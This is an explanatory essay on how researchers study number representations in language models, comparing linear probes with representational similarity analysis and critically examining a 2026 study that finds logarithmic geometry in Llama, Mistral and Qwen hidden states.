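# Global geometry and linear probes in the study of how language models encode numbers

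## Two ways to ask how a model encodes a number

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. When the text contains a number such as 578, the network converts the numeral into long lists of values called activations and computes with those. Researchers who study number encoding examine how the activations relate to the size of the number. They ask whether 578 and 579 produce similar activations, whether the activations change as much from 10 to 20 as from 510 to 520, and whether a simple formula can recover the number from the activations.

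Researchers study how a language model encodes numbers in two main ways. Some measure how far apart the activations for many different numbers lie. Others train a linear probe, a formula that takes the activations for one number and estimates its value. The conclusions appear to conflict. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) argues from the arrangement of the activations that the scale is logarithmic, so that the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) bases the conclusion in its title on probes. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) proposes that both are right. Whether both can be right depends on what each method measures and what "linear" means in each case.

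### From numeral to hidden state

Before the network processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes. Model families cut numerals differently. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) give the example of 578, which Llama 3, Pythia and OLMo 2 read as one token, and Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 read as the three tokens 5, 7 and 8. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists PaLM and the early Llama models among those with single-digit tokens, and recent open-source GPT models among those with a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits.

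Longer numerals need several tokens in either case. Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left, according to *IGC* (2025), a paper on building a calculator into that model. The model therefore splits 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7. The token 123 stands for 1.23 million in that numeral but for 1,230 in 1234. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) compared this grouping with a right-to-left one, which they obtained by putting commas into the numbers. Right-to-left grouping splits 1234567 into 1, 234 and 567, which line up with millions and thousands.

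These details matter because the length of a numeral is roughly the logarithm of its value. Each extra digit means a number about ten times as large, so a network that encoded only the number of digits would separate numbers in a way that looks coarsely logarithmic. Papers seldom report enough to check for this. In a survey of 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning, Baeumel and colleagues found that only about 10% reported how the models they evaluated split numerals.

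After tokenization, the network assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of activation values, and updates that vector in a series of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 values, while Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers and hidden states of 3,584 values. A researcher can therefore look for a number in dozens of hidden states, and the results may differ from layer to layer.

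The choice of token matters too. In these models a hidden state can reflect only its own token and earlier ones. If the tokens are 5, 7 and 8, the hidden state at 7 can carry information about 57 but not about 578, so Zhu and colleagues probe the input numbers at the last digit. AlQuabeh and colleagues put the number in a short prompt and take the hidden state at the equals sign that follows it. The rest of the sentence also affects the hidden state. To reduce that effect, Cacioli places each number in five different carrier sentences and averages the five vectors.

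### The linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each value in the hidden state by a fixed weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

prediction = h·w + b

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. The same w and b must work for every number. Geometrically, w gives a direction in the space of hidden states. The prediction changes at a constant rate as h moves along that direction and stays the same if h moves at right angles to it.

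The quantity that the probe should return is the probe target, y. It may be the number itself, x, or its logarithm. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) uses log₂ x, as do Zhu and colleagues. Researchers find w and b by ridge regression, which minimises

Σ (y − h·w − b)² + λ‖w‖²

over a set of training examples. The sum is the squared error of the predictions. The second term, the ridge penalty, grows with the size of the weights, and the setting λ controls how much it counts. Without a penalty, a probe with thousands of weights can use large, finely balanced ones to match accidents of the training examples.

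For the same reason, a probe is judged by its score on held-out data, meaning examples that were not used to fit it. Zhu and colleagues used 1,000 entries for each length of number from two to ten digits, with 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. A score on the fitted examples can mislead. In Cacioli's work, a probe with 4,096 weights, fitted to 26 numbers, reproduced their logarithms perfectly at every layer. Cacioli rightly attributes this to the surplus of weights rather than the quality of the encoding, since a probe with that many weights could match almost any 26 values.

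The usual score is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's total squared error to the targets' total squared deviation from their mean. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always guesses the mean scores 0, and a bad probe can score below 0 on held-out data.

### The dissimilarity matrix and RSA

Distance studies mostly rely on representational similarity analysis (RSA). *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) introduced the method to relate brain activity, behaviour and computational models to one another. Comparing a brain region directly with a network would require a rule for matching neurons to network units, so RSA compares tables of distances instead. Applied to numbers in a language model, RSA has four steps.

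1. Choose a layer and a set of numbers, and record the hidden state for each number.
2. Compute the distance between the hidden states of every pair and enter it in a table, the dissimilarity matrix. Common choices are the Euclidean (straight-line) distance and the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors.
3. Write down the matrix that a hypothesis predicts.
4. Correlate the two matrices.

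On a linear scale, the predicted distance between two numbers is their difference. On a logarithmic scale, it is the difference between their logarithms, so equal ratios give equal distances. Cacioli calls the logarithmic version the Weber matrix, after Weber's law in psychology, under which the smallest difference a person can notice grows in proportion to the size of the thing judged. For the numbers 1, 10 and 100, the linear hypothesis predicts a distance of 9 between 1 and 10 and 90 between 10 and 100, while the logarithmic hypothesis, using base 10, predicts a distance of 1 for both pairs.

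| | Linear: to 1 | to 10 | to 100 | Logarithmic: to 1 | to 10 | to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 | 0 | 9 | 99 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| From 10 | 9 | 0 | 90 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| From 100 | 99 | 90 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

On the linear scale, 10 is much closer to 1 than to 100, but on the logarithmic scale it is exactly halfway between them.

For the fourth step, most studies use Spearman correlation, which replaces each distance with its rank and then correlates the ranks. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends rank correlation because a hypothesis often predicts which pairs lie further apart but not by how much. However, rank correlation ignores the sizes of the distances. Suppose the distance between hidden states is 4.0 for 1 and 10, 4.2 for 10 and 100, and 7.9 for 1 and 100. These distances look logarithmic, because the first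 two are nearly equal and the third is about twice as large. But their rank order is the one the linear hypothesis predicts, so Spearman correlation gives that hypothesis a perfect 1. The logarithmic hypothesis gets only 0.87 because it predicts a tie between the two shorter distances.

Three numbers are too few. Larger sets contain pairs that the two scales put in opposite orders. For example, 100 and 110 are further apart than 1 and 2 by difference, but closer together by ratio. Cacioli uses 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000, which make 325 pairs. Cacioli also fits the distances directly, once as a + b·|n₁ − n₂| and once as a + b·|log n₁ − log n₂|, and compares the fits. The R² of each fit measures how well the formula predicts distances between pairs. It differs from the R² of a probe, which measures how well a formula recovers individual numbers.

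Those 325 distances are not independent, because each number takes part in 25 of them. One oddly placed hidden state therefore shifts 25 entries, and an ordinary significance test would overstate the evidence. A Mantel permutation test deals with this by repeatedly shuffling the labels of the numbers in one matrix, moving whole rows and columns together, and recomputing the correlation. The p-value is the share of shuffles (Cacioli runs 10,000) that give a correlation at least as high as the real one. Three numbers have only six possible orders, so no result could be statistically significant; the toolbox by Nili and colleagues requires at least 20 items.

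A significant Mantel test shows that two matrices are related, but not that one hypothesis fits better than another. The linear and logarithmic matrices both predict larger distances for numbers that lie further apart, so real distances can correlate significantly with both. Nili and colleagues explain that shuffling labels is the wrong way to choose between hypotheses, because it simulates the case where neither is related to the data. They recommend testing the difference between the two correlations instead, for example by resampling the items.

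RSA and probing therefore measure different properties of the same hidden states. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) make this point in *Representational geometry* about classifiers, which sort items into categories. Two categories can be separable under many different arrangements of the items, so successful decoding does not determine the arrangement. Similarly, a probe for numbers tests whether a suitable direction exists, whereas the distances in RSA depend on everything that distinguishes one hidden state from another.

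### What "linear" and "local" can mean

The word "linear" covers at least four claims in this literature.

| Claim | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| x has a linear readout | One fixed w and b make h·w + b close to x for every number in the range |
| log x has a linear readout | One fixed w and b make h·w + b close to log x for every number in the range |
| Numbers lie on a linear scale | The distance between two hidden states is proportional to the difference between the two numbers |
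| A curve looks straight over a short range | Between two nearby numbers, the curve stays close to the straight line that joins them |

An imaginary model shows how much the answers to these two questions can differ. Suppose its hidden state moves along a single direction by an amount equal to log₁₀ x, with no other variation. The numbers then lie on a logarithmic scale, so a linear probe can read off log x exactly, but none can read off x accurately across the range from 1 to 1,000. Over short ranges, the logarithm is still nearly linear. Between 100 and 110, its value at the midpoint departs from a straight line by about 1% of its rise over that range, compared with 40% between 1 and 1,000.

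Researchers do not always mean the same one of these claims. Zhu and colleagues test for linear readout by checking whether a small nonlinear network recovers the numbers better than a linear probe does. Since their target is a logarithm, they are testing whether log x has a linear readout. AlQuabeh and colleagues cite that work for the assumption that models represent numbers in a uniform linear fashion, which is a claim about spacing. In the theory of neural networks, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) similarly distinguishes the assumption of linear representation from that of linear accessibility, which concerns how precisely the next layer can get at a stored feature.

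"Local" is just as ambiguous. It can refer to a narrow range of numbers, such as 100 to 110, and only in this sense is it relevant that smooth curves look straight close up. It can also refer to the spacing of neighbours. Cacioli defines "local precision" as 1 divided by the distance between the hidden states of adjacent numbers in the set, so it rises as neighbours get closer together. Finally, it can refer to recovering single numbers, since a probe returns an estimate for one number, while RSA uses all pairs at once.

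A probe that recovers single numbers can cover a wide range. Zhu and colleagues fit one set of weights to numbers from two to ten digits long, a span of nine powers of ten. The fact that a logarithm is nearly straight over a short interval, such as 100 to 110, cannot alone explain the success of such a probe.

### The proposal

Cacioli states the proposal twice, with somewhat different reasons. The review of earlier work describes a smooth logarithmic encoding as "globally logarithmic" and "locally linear enough for linear probes to succeed". On this account, AlQuabeh and colleagues are right about the geometry, and Zhu and colleagues are right that probes recover values. Their findings differ because RSA and the fitting of distance formulas measure global geometry, while probe accuracy measures local recovery. This explanation uses "local" to describe the measurement, although the quoted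 phrase uses it to describe the curve.

The discussion section's explanation for why probes succeed is that "the compression is smooth and monotonic". That is a weaker property than being nearly straight. If larger numbers always lie further along a curve, some function can turn positions on the curve back into numbers, but that function need not be linear. According to the same passage, RSA would give similar correlations for any smooth monotonic compression, so the geometric half of the proposal is only that the distances are log-compressive, not that the model stores the logarithm as a single quantity.

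AlQuabeh and colleagues give an earlier version of the idea in the related work section of their February 2025 paper. They write that "logarithmic functions can appear linear over small local intervals", and that this may explain why researchers so often assume that models represent numbers linearly. They name two methods that might mislead researchers in this way because they examine small variations in activations: partial least squares (PLS), which fits a projection of the hidden states to a target, and activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They suggest that reported linear effects could come from testing narrow ranges of numbers, and that a wider range might reveal a logarithmic pattern.

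On the 2025 version, the encoding only appears linear, and the appearance should fade as the range of numbers widens. This is easy to test but does little to explain a probe that works across nine powers of ten. On Cacioli's version, such probes really do succeed, and they do so because of the shape of the logarithmic curve. That can be correct only if the curve is straight enough over the whole range on which the probe was fitted, or if the probe is recovering something other than x.

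## What each measure can show in theory

In the imaginary model above, whose hidden state contains only log₁₀ x, a linear probe recovers log x exactly but x only approximately. The approximation error is easy to calculate and depends on how much the logarithm curves over the range of numbers tested.

### How straight a logarithm is

Draw the graph of log x between the smallest and the largest number, and join its two ends with a straight line, the chord. Only the ratio r of the largest number to the smallest matters, so let x run from 1 to r. If both lines are rescaled to rise from 0 to 1, the gap between them is

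gap(x) = ln x / ln r − (x − 1) / (r − 1)

The gap between the logarithm and its chord is widest at x = (r − 1) / ln r. When the numbers span a factor of 2, this is x = 1.443. The logarithm has made 52.9% of its total rise there and the chord 44.3%, so the gap is 8.6% of the rise. The gap is 1.2% for a factor of 1.1 and 27% for a factor of 10. For small ranges it is close to (ln r)/8, so there is no threshold below which a logarithm becomes linear.

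The widest gap is the same share of the range when x is plotted against log x, the relation a probe for x has to fit. Reading x off the chord gives an error of up to 0.12 for numbers from 100 to 110, 2.4 for numbers from 1 to 10, and 576 for numbers from 1 to 1,000.

A fitted line does better than the chord because it can pass between the extremes. Its R² is the squared correlation between x and log x:

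R² = Cov(x, ln x)² / (Var x · Var ln x)

The result depends on the range and on how the numbers are sampled. If numbers are evenly spread between 1 and 1,000, 90% of them lie above 100. A log-uniform sample has as many numbers between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. The last column of the table concerns RSA.

| Largest number ÷ smallest | Widest gap from the chord | R² for x, evenly spread | R² for x, log-uniform | Correlation of linear and logarithmic matrices, evenly spread |
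|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2% | 0.9998 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| 2 | 8.6% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 27% | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 58% | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

For evenly spread numbers, R² never falls below 0.75, however wide the range. As the range widens, x approaches N·U, where N is the largest number and U is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of U is 1/12, the variance of ln U is 1 and their covariance is 1/4, so R² tends to (1/4)²/(1/12) = 3/4.

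A high R² for x therefore does not guarantee a linear scale or even useful predictions. For evenly spread numbers from 1 to 10, the best linear fit of x on ln x is −1.14 + 4.26 ln x. Its R² is 0.93, but it predicts −1.1 for 1, 5.7 for 5 and 8.7 for 10. For a log-uniform sample from 1 to 1,000, the best fit predicts −164 for 1, 248 for 100 and 454 for 1,000. In both cases, the predictions are too high in the middle of the range and too low at both ends, a pattern that R² alone does not show.

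The same calculation limits what local linearity can explain. A probe that reads x from log₁₀ x needs a weight of about 230 near 100 and about 2,300 near 1,000, where equal steps in x produce steps a tenth as large in the hidden state. A separate probe for each narrow range would work well, but a single probe has one set of weights for the whole range. Cacioli's description of a logarithmic encoding as linear enough locally for probes to succeed is therefore true only of separate probes.

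RSA is also least informative over narrow ranges. Between 100 and 110, the linear hypothesis predicts equal distances between neighbours, while the logarithmic one predicts that the step from 100 to 101 is 9% longer than the step from 109 to 110. The last column of the table gives the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two predicted dissimilarity matrices. When the largest number is twice the smallest, the correlation is 0.99, so hidden states on a perfectly logarithmic scale would still match the linear matrix almost perfectly. A little noise, or one oddly placed number, could reverse the ranking of the two hypotheses. When the largest number is 1,000 times the smallest, the correlation drops to 0.73, which makes the hypotheses easier to distinguish. For evenly spread numbers, it stays above 0.71 however wide the range. The two matrices are always correlated to some degree because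 in both of them the distance between two numbers grows when the larger one increases or the smaller one decreases.

### A small coordinate that holds the number

A probe can recover x over a wide range from hidden states with logarithmic distances, without any help from local linearity. Consider a hidden state with two coordinates:

h(x) = (log₁₀ x, 0.0001x)

Suppose a model represents each number x as the state (log₁₀ x, x/10,000). From 1 to 1,000, the first coordinate changes by 3 and the second by only 0.1. The distance between the states for 1 and 1,000 is 3.0017, compared with 3 on a purely logarithmic scale, and no pair is more than about 2.6% further apart than the logarithm predicts. In a log-uniform sample, the second coordinate accounts for 0.07% of the total variance. Yet a linear probe with weights (0, 10,000) recovers x exactly for every number.

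Those large weights make the readout sensitive to noise. If each coordinate has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the weight of 10,000 turns it into an error of 10,000σ in x. The best linear probe reduces this error by using both coordinates. With unlimited training data and a log-uniform sample from 1 to 1,000, it gives the following results.

| Noise σ | R² for x | Typical error in x | R² for log x |
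|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.87 | 81 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 140 | 0.99 |

At σ = 0.1, the noise hides the small coordinate, and R² for x returns to 0.62, the value from the logarithm alone. The distances change much less. Noise with σ = 0.01 adds an average of 0.0004 to each squared distance, while the squared distance between 1 and 2 is 0.09. RSA would give almost the same result with this noise as without it, even though the typical error in x rises from 0 to 81.

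A ridge penalty has the same effect on the weights, because noise raises the expected squared error by σ²‖w‖², which equals the ridge penalty with λ = σ² when the squared error is averaged over the examples. Two probe studies of the same hidden states could therefore reach different conclusions about x because they used different penalties.

The example also works only over a limited range of numbers. With the same coefficient, neighbouring numbers near 10,000 differ more than twice as much in the second coordinate as in the first, so the distances are no longer logarithmic. Keeping them logarithmic up to ten billion would require a coefficient of about 10⁻¹¹. Noise of 0.001 would then produce a typical error of up to 100 million. That is only 1% of the largest number, so R² could still be high, but the readout would be useless for small numbers.

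A probe's errors can show which quantity it is recovering. A probe that reads a small coordinate proportional to x has roughly the same absolute error for small and large numbers, while one that recovers log x has roughly the same relative error, about 2.3% when the noise in log₁₀ x is 0.01. If the probe relies on the logarithm being nearly straight, its errors follow the curved pattern described above.

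### Stretching the space

The small coordinate is small only because of the scale chosen for it. Multiplying it by a million makes the hidden state (log₁₀ x, 100x). The distance from 1 to 10 is then about 900 and the distance from 10 to 100 is about 9,000, so the scale is nearly linear. Probes for x and log x both still work perfectly, although the weight in the probe for x changes from 10,000 to 0.01.

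Suppose we replace every hidden state h with Ah, where A is any invertible matrix, meaning one whose effect another matrix can undo. A linear probe with weights (Aᵀ)⁻¹w on Ah gives the same output as one with weights w on h. A probe trained without a penalty on its weights can therefore recover the same quantities after the change, even though the distances between hidden states can change almost arbitrarily. So a perfect probe result is compatible with distances that follow a linear scale, a logarithmic scale or neither.

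Rotations and shifts preserve the distances as well. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) point out in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that they also leave a ridge probe's accuracy unchanged if the probe has a constant term. Stretching changes the accuracy because the penalty depends on the size of the weights. Ridge probes are thus slightly sensitive to geometry in a way that unpenalised probes are not.

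How much the geometry reveals about linear readouts depends on how completely it is known. A complete table of exact Euclidean distances fixes the arrangement of the points up to rotation, reflection and shift, so in principle it determines what can be read out linearly for those numbers. A correlation between that table and a hypothesized distance matrix is not enough to determine this. For example, the state log₁₀ x alone and the two-coordinate state h both match the logarithmic matrix almost perfectly, but a linear readout can recover x exactly only from h.

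A real language model's hidden states can be stretched without changing its output, at least at the final layer. The model computes the probability of each possible next token from the product of the final hidden state and a vector for that token, so adjusting the token vectors can compensate for the stretch. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2026) starts from a known theorem about the converse. If two models of this kind give identical probabilities, and their hidden states and token vectors vary in every dimension of the space, then their final hidden states differ only by an invertible linear map. Two models could therefore behave identically on all prompts and share all linear readouts at that layer, while one had logarithmic distances between numbers and the other had linear ones. The theorem does not determine which version training would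 produce.

It also requires exactly equal probabilities. Two models can have similar outputs by the usual measure, the KL divergence, but hidden states that no linear map can align. This can happen when the models differ on tokens to which both assign extremely low probability. Nielsen and colleagues prove a guarantee for a stricter measure, based on differences between logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. In their experiments, student models trained to match a teacher's logits kept more of its linearly readable concepts than students trained to match its probabilities under the KL divergence.

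### More dimensions than numbers

Suppose that a model gives each of 26 numbers its own coordinate, equal to 1 for that number and 0 for all others. Every pair of hidden states is then √2 apart, so the dissimilarity matrix contains no information about magnitude. A linear probe still returns the correct value for all 26 numbers, because its weights are a list of those values. It could fit their logarithms, or any other values assigned to them, equally well. The probe can't predict the value of a twenty-seventh number with its own coordinate, because that coordinate was 0 in all the training data.

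If three hidden states lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and have the arbitrary labels 7, −3 and 40, a linear probe with weights (−10, 33) and constant 7 reproduces all three labels. In general, a linear probe can fit any labels for n items exactly if the hidden states have at least n − 1 dimensions and do not all lie in a flat space of fewer than n − 1 dimensions, as three points on a line do.

This is why the probe that Cacioli fitted to 26 numbers was perfect at every layer. Such a probe cannot help choose a layer, and it does not identify a unique direction for magnitude. Cacioli acknowledges both problems. As a check, he requires the direction of greatest variance among the 26 states to have a correlation above 0.80 with log magnitude. But x itself has a correlation of 0.76 with log x over those numbers, so a direction linear in x would almost have passed.

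Adding more numbers reduces overfitting only gradually. For random labels, the expected R² of an unpenalised probe on its own training examples is the number of weights divided by n − 1, where n is the number of examples. With 4,096 weights and the 7,200 training examples that Zhu and colleagues used, that is 0.57. Testing the probe on held-out examples reveals the overfitting. Another safeguard is the control task that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) describes its purpose as establishing that a probe reveals structure in the model and has not simply learned the task.

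Having too few items also undermines any measure that is unchanged by invertible linear maps. When there are more dimensions than items, such a map can turn almost any arrangement of the items into almost any other, so the measure gives the same result for both. Distance-based measures avoid this problem because stretching changes their results.

### Similarity as decoding averaged over many targets

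Harvey and colleagues connect distances to linear readouts by showing that several common similarity measures are averages over linear readouts. They compare two representations, X and Y, of the same M items, which could come from two layers of a model. Each representation is a matrix with one row per item, centred so that every column has mean zero.

The derivation begins with one target z, a list of M values to decode. For X, the decoder uses the weights w that maximise

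(1/M) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀG(X)w

Here G(X) = aC + bI sets the penalty, C is the covariance matrix of X, I is the identity matrix, and a and b are constants. The solution is w* = (1/M) G(X)⁻¹Xᵀz, which is ridge regression when a = 1 and b = λ. The same procedure gives weights v* for Y. The agreement between the two decoders is the inner product of their outputs:

⟨Xw*, Yv*⟩ = zᵀ K_X K_Y z, where K_X = (1/M) X G(X)⁻¹Xᵀ

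K_X is a table of similarities between items in X, and K_Y is the corresponding table for Y. The last step is to average the agreement over many targets. If the values assigned to different items are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the average is Tr(K_X K_Y), the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables.

Different penalties produce different known measures. With a = 0, dividing by the size of each table gives linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the tables of inner products between items. With a = 1 and b = 0, the same normalisation gives a score based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds directions in the two representations that correlate with each other. Applying an invertible linear map to a representation does not change the CCA score, but it can change CKA, as Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) note in *Universality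 and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. Rotation and uniform scaling do not change CKA.

RSA is largely equivalent to CKA once it includes a centring step, as Williams (2024) shows in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*. Williams (2025) extends this to nonlinear variants in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*. However, Cacioli's version of RSA correlates the ranks of uncentred distances, so these results are only an approximate guide to it.

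The assumption about targets matters more for numbers. If the target values for different items are uncorrelated, the value for 100 gives no information about the value for 101, so a typical target is a set of random labels. Both x and log x are smooth, and each is only one of the many targets in the average. In an appendix, Harvey and colleagues outline a version for smoother targets. They also suggest that comparing decoders on one fixed target may suit studies that start from a specific hypothesis. Probing for numbers is closer to that approach.

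A comparison of formulas shows what changes when there is only one target. Split the variation of the hidden states into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by variance. Let λᵢ be the variance along component i, and let cᵢ be the squared correlation between that component and the target. Then

R² of an unpenalised probe = Σ cᵢ

CKA between hidden states and target = Σ λᵢcᵢ / √(Σ λᵢ²)

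The probe's score counts every component with any variance equally, whereas CKA weights each component by its variance. For the two-coordinate state h, with x sampled log-uniformly from 1 to 1,000, the probe's R² is 1 for both log x and x, while CKA is 1.00 for log x and 0.62 for x. Multiplying the second coordinate by a million swaps the two CKA scores but leaves both probe scores at 1.

An average over targets can also hide a large difference on the target of interest. CKA between the one-coordinate state log₁₀ x and the two-coordinate state h is 1.00 to six decimal places, yet the best linear readout of x has an R² of 0.62 from log₁₀ x and 1 from h. The CCA-based score is 0.71, because it gives the small coordinate full weight. This weighting also makes CCA less stable. According to *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025), small perturbations can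 disturb CCA when some directions have far less variance than others, as in h.

Harvey and colleagues also consider the Procrustes distance, the mismatch that remains after rotating one set of points to match the other as closely as possible. A small Procrustes distance between suitably normalised representations guarantees that their decoders agree on average over targets, but not necessarily on each target. Average agreement between decoders guarantees a small Procrustes distance only if the difference between the two similarity tables is concentrated in a few dimensions, so similar geometry is the stronger condition.

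### Decodable features with little variance

Several recent experiments suggest that trained networks give useful features unequal shares of the variance, as in the two-coordinate state. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network trained to classify inputs by two features, one a simple linear function of the input and the other highly nonlinear. The network learned both features perfectly, and its last step was a linear classification for each. Yet in the layer just before that step, the simple feature explained over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one only about 5%.

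This imbalance distorted RSA. A network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the simple one and very different from networks trained only on the nonlinear one. The gap narrowed when the nonlinear feature was trained first, so the order of learning is part of the cause. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), the earlier paper that reported these experiments, also found other influences, such as how common a feature is in the training data. Something similar could plausibly happen with numbers if a rough sense of magnitude is easier to learn or more often useful than an exact value.

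RSA may depend on only a small part of a representation. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) used RSA to compare two people's brain responses, first with the full data and then with only the first ten principal components, and the similarity matrices hardly changed.

Shen and colleagues measured decodability and variance separately. They trained ordinary probes to read features from hidden states, and "encoding probes" to predict the hidden states from a set of known features. By removing one feature from the set, they could measure how much variance only that feature explains. In the speech model wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. But information about speech sounds contributed more to the hidden states than the speaker's identity did. In a version fine-tuned to recognise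 speakers, speech sounds remained decodable in the top layers while explaining a negligible share of the variance. The contributions depend partly on how richly the researchers describe each feature, so the rankings are approximate.

A model can use a direction that has little variance. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) found that two directions hold 90% of the variance at the final layer of GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI. Removing the variation along them did not harm the model's predictions. Keeping only 32 directions, which held 99% of the variance, raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 29 to 269. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-2's middle layers, where perplexity was still 145 with about 99.9% of the variance kept. The second coordinate of h, with 0.07% of the variance, would have been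 small enough to fall within the discarded part.

How concentrated the variance is depends on the model and the layer. In Quemy's measurements, Pythia models showed no such concentration, while Qwen models showed it in a middle layer but not at the end. He also measured variance across ordinary Wikipedia text, where a direction that separates some kinds of token from others could dominate. That same direction could be almost constant across a list of numbers in the same sentence, in which case it would not affect the distances between them.

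An encoding probe for numbers could predict their hidden states from log x and x together, then omit each in turn. For the two-coordinate state h and a log-uniform sample from 1 to 1,000, omitting log x would leave 38% of the variance unexplained, while omitting x would leave only 0.03%, even though an ordinary probe recovers both log x and x perfectly.

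## Studies that compare distances between number representations

The numbers in Cacioli's main experiment span a factor of 1,000, which is wide enough for RSA to distinguish a logarithmic scale from a linear one. Over that range, the distances between hidden states track the ratios between numbers much more closely than the differences. Over short ranges, the distances depend heavily on the digits, and no smooth scale describes them well.

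### Distances from 1 to 1,000

Cacioli, an independent researcher working alone, registered the hypotheses and pass marks before collecting the data for the March 2026 preprint. The 26 numbers are 1 to 10, 15, the tens from 20 to 90, and 100, 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000. The main results come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

The logarithmic hypothesis counted as better than the linear one in a layer if it met two criteria. Its distance matrix had to have the higher rank correlation with the model's distances, with a significant Mantel test, and its distance formula had to have the lower AIC (Akaike information criterion), which falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters. The hypothesis had to meet both criteria in at least 9 of a model's upper 16 layers. It met them in all 16 layers of both models, for both cosine and Euclidean distances. It also met them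 in every layer for durations from one second to one year and for lengths from one metre to 1,000 kilometres. However, the layers are not independent tests, because each one starts from the output of the layer before.

At the layers where Llama's fit was best, the two hypotheses scored as follows.

| | Logarithmic | Linear |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the model's distances | 0.93 to 0.96 | 0.51 to 0.69 |
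| R² of the distance formula | 0.83 to 0.88 | 0.14 to 0.32 |

The linear and logarithmic hypotheses overlap. If the distances between these 26 numbers followed the logarithm exactly, the linear formula would still have an R² of 0.35. Its actual R² is lower, so the overlap is enough to explain the linear scores, and they do not mean that the distances are partly linear.

Digit count is harder to rule out. Suppose a model encoded only the number of digits, in equal steps from one digit to four. The logarithmic formula would fit that model's distances with an R² of 0.64, compared with 0.36 for the linear formula, so it would do better in the AIC comparison even though the model did not distinguish 10 from 90. A better fit than the linear formula is therefore weak evidence of a smooth scale. Llama's R² of 0.83 to 0.88 is better evidence, since it is well above the 0.64 that digit count alone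 would produce.

Cacioli also put log-magnitude and digit count into the same analysis. Log-magnitude had a partial R² of 55% to 63%, and digit count had a partial R² of 8% to 15%. Neither figure includes the variance that both can explain, which is large because the difference in digit count has a correlation of 0.80 with the difference in logarithm across the 325 pairs. The conclusion that digit structure is real but secondary seems right for numbers this far apart.

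To measure how compressed the scale is, Cacioli fitted a power law:

distance = a + b·|n₁^β − n₂^β|

An exponent β of 1 gives a linear scale. As β approaches 0, the formula approaches the logarithmic one, because n^β is close to 1 + β ln n and the constant b absorbs the factor β. With β = 0.01, the step from 100 to 1,000 is only 5% longer than the step from 1 to 10, whereas with β = 1 it is 100 times as long. The estimate of β was about 0.01 for Llama and Mistral, and later for a third model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

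Such close agreement is odd because the formulas fit Qwen much less well than the other two. One possible reason is that the fitting procedure did not allow exponents below 0.01. If so, the best exponent might be negative, which would make the scale even more compressed than a logarithm. The exponent is good evidence against a linear scale, but it does not establish an exact logarithm. Cacioli compared only linear, logarithmic and power-law curves, and concedes that other smooth compressions would score about as well in RSA.

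Small numbers are much more common in text than large ones, so word frequency could explain the geometry. To test this, Cacioli matched the 26 numbers with 26 nouns of similar probability. The distances between the nouns correlated much more strongly with differences in meaning (rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.66) than with differences in frequency (0.04 to 0.17). The version of Llama without instruction training had almost the same geometry as the instruction-trained one, so the model acquires the pattern while learning to predict text.

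The check on tokenization is weaker. Limiting the analysis to single-token numbers changed the R² by only 0.006, but for Llama this excludes just one of the 26 numbers, and Mistral has no single-token numbers to test. Mistral and Qwen split numerals into digits, and the hidden state comes from the last digit. Of the 26 numbers, 16 end in 0, and all of those are 10 or larger. The last token alone therefore separates most of the larger numbers from the single digits, whether or not the model represents their size.

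Cacioli registered a test with number words but did not run it. The test would have been useful because number words do not gain a digit at 10, 100 and 1,000. If "ninety" and "one hundred" had the same spacing as 90 and 100, the written form of the numerals could not be the cause of that spacing.

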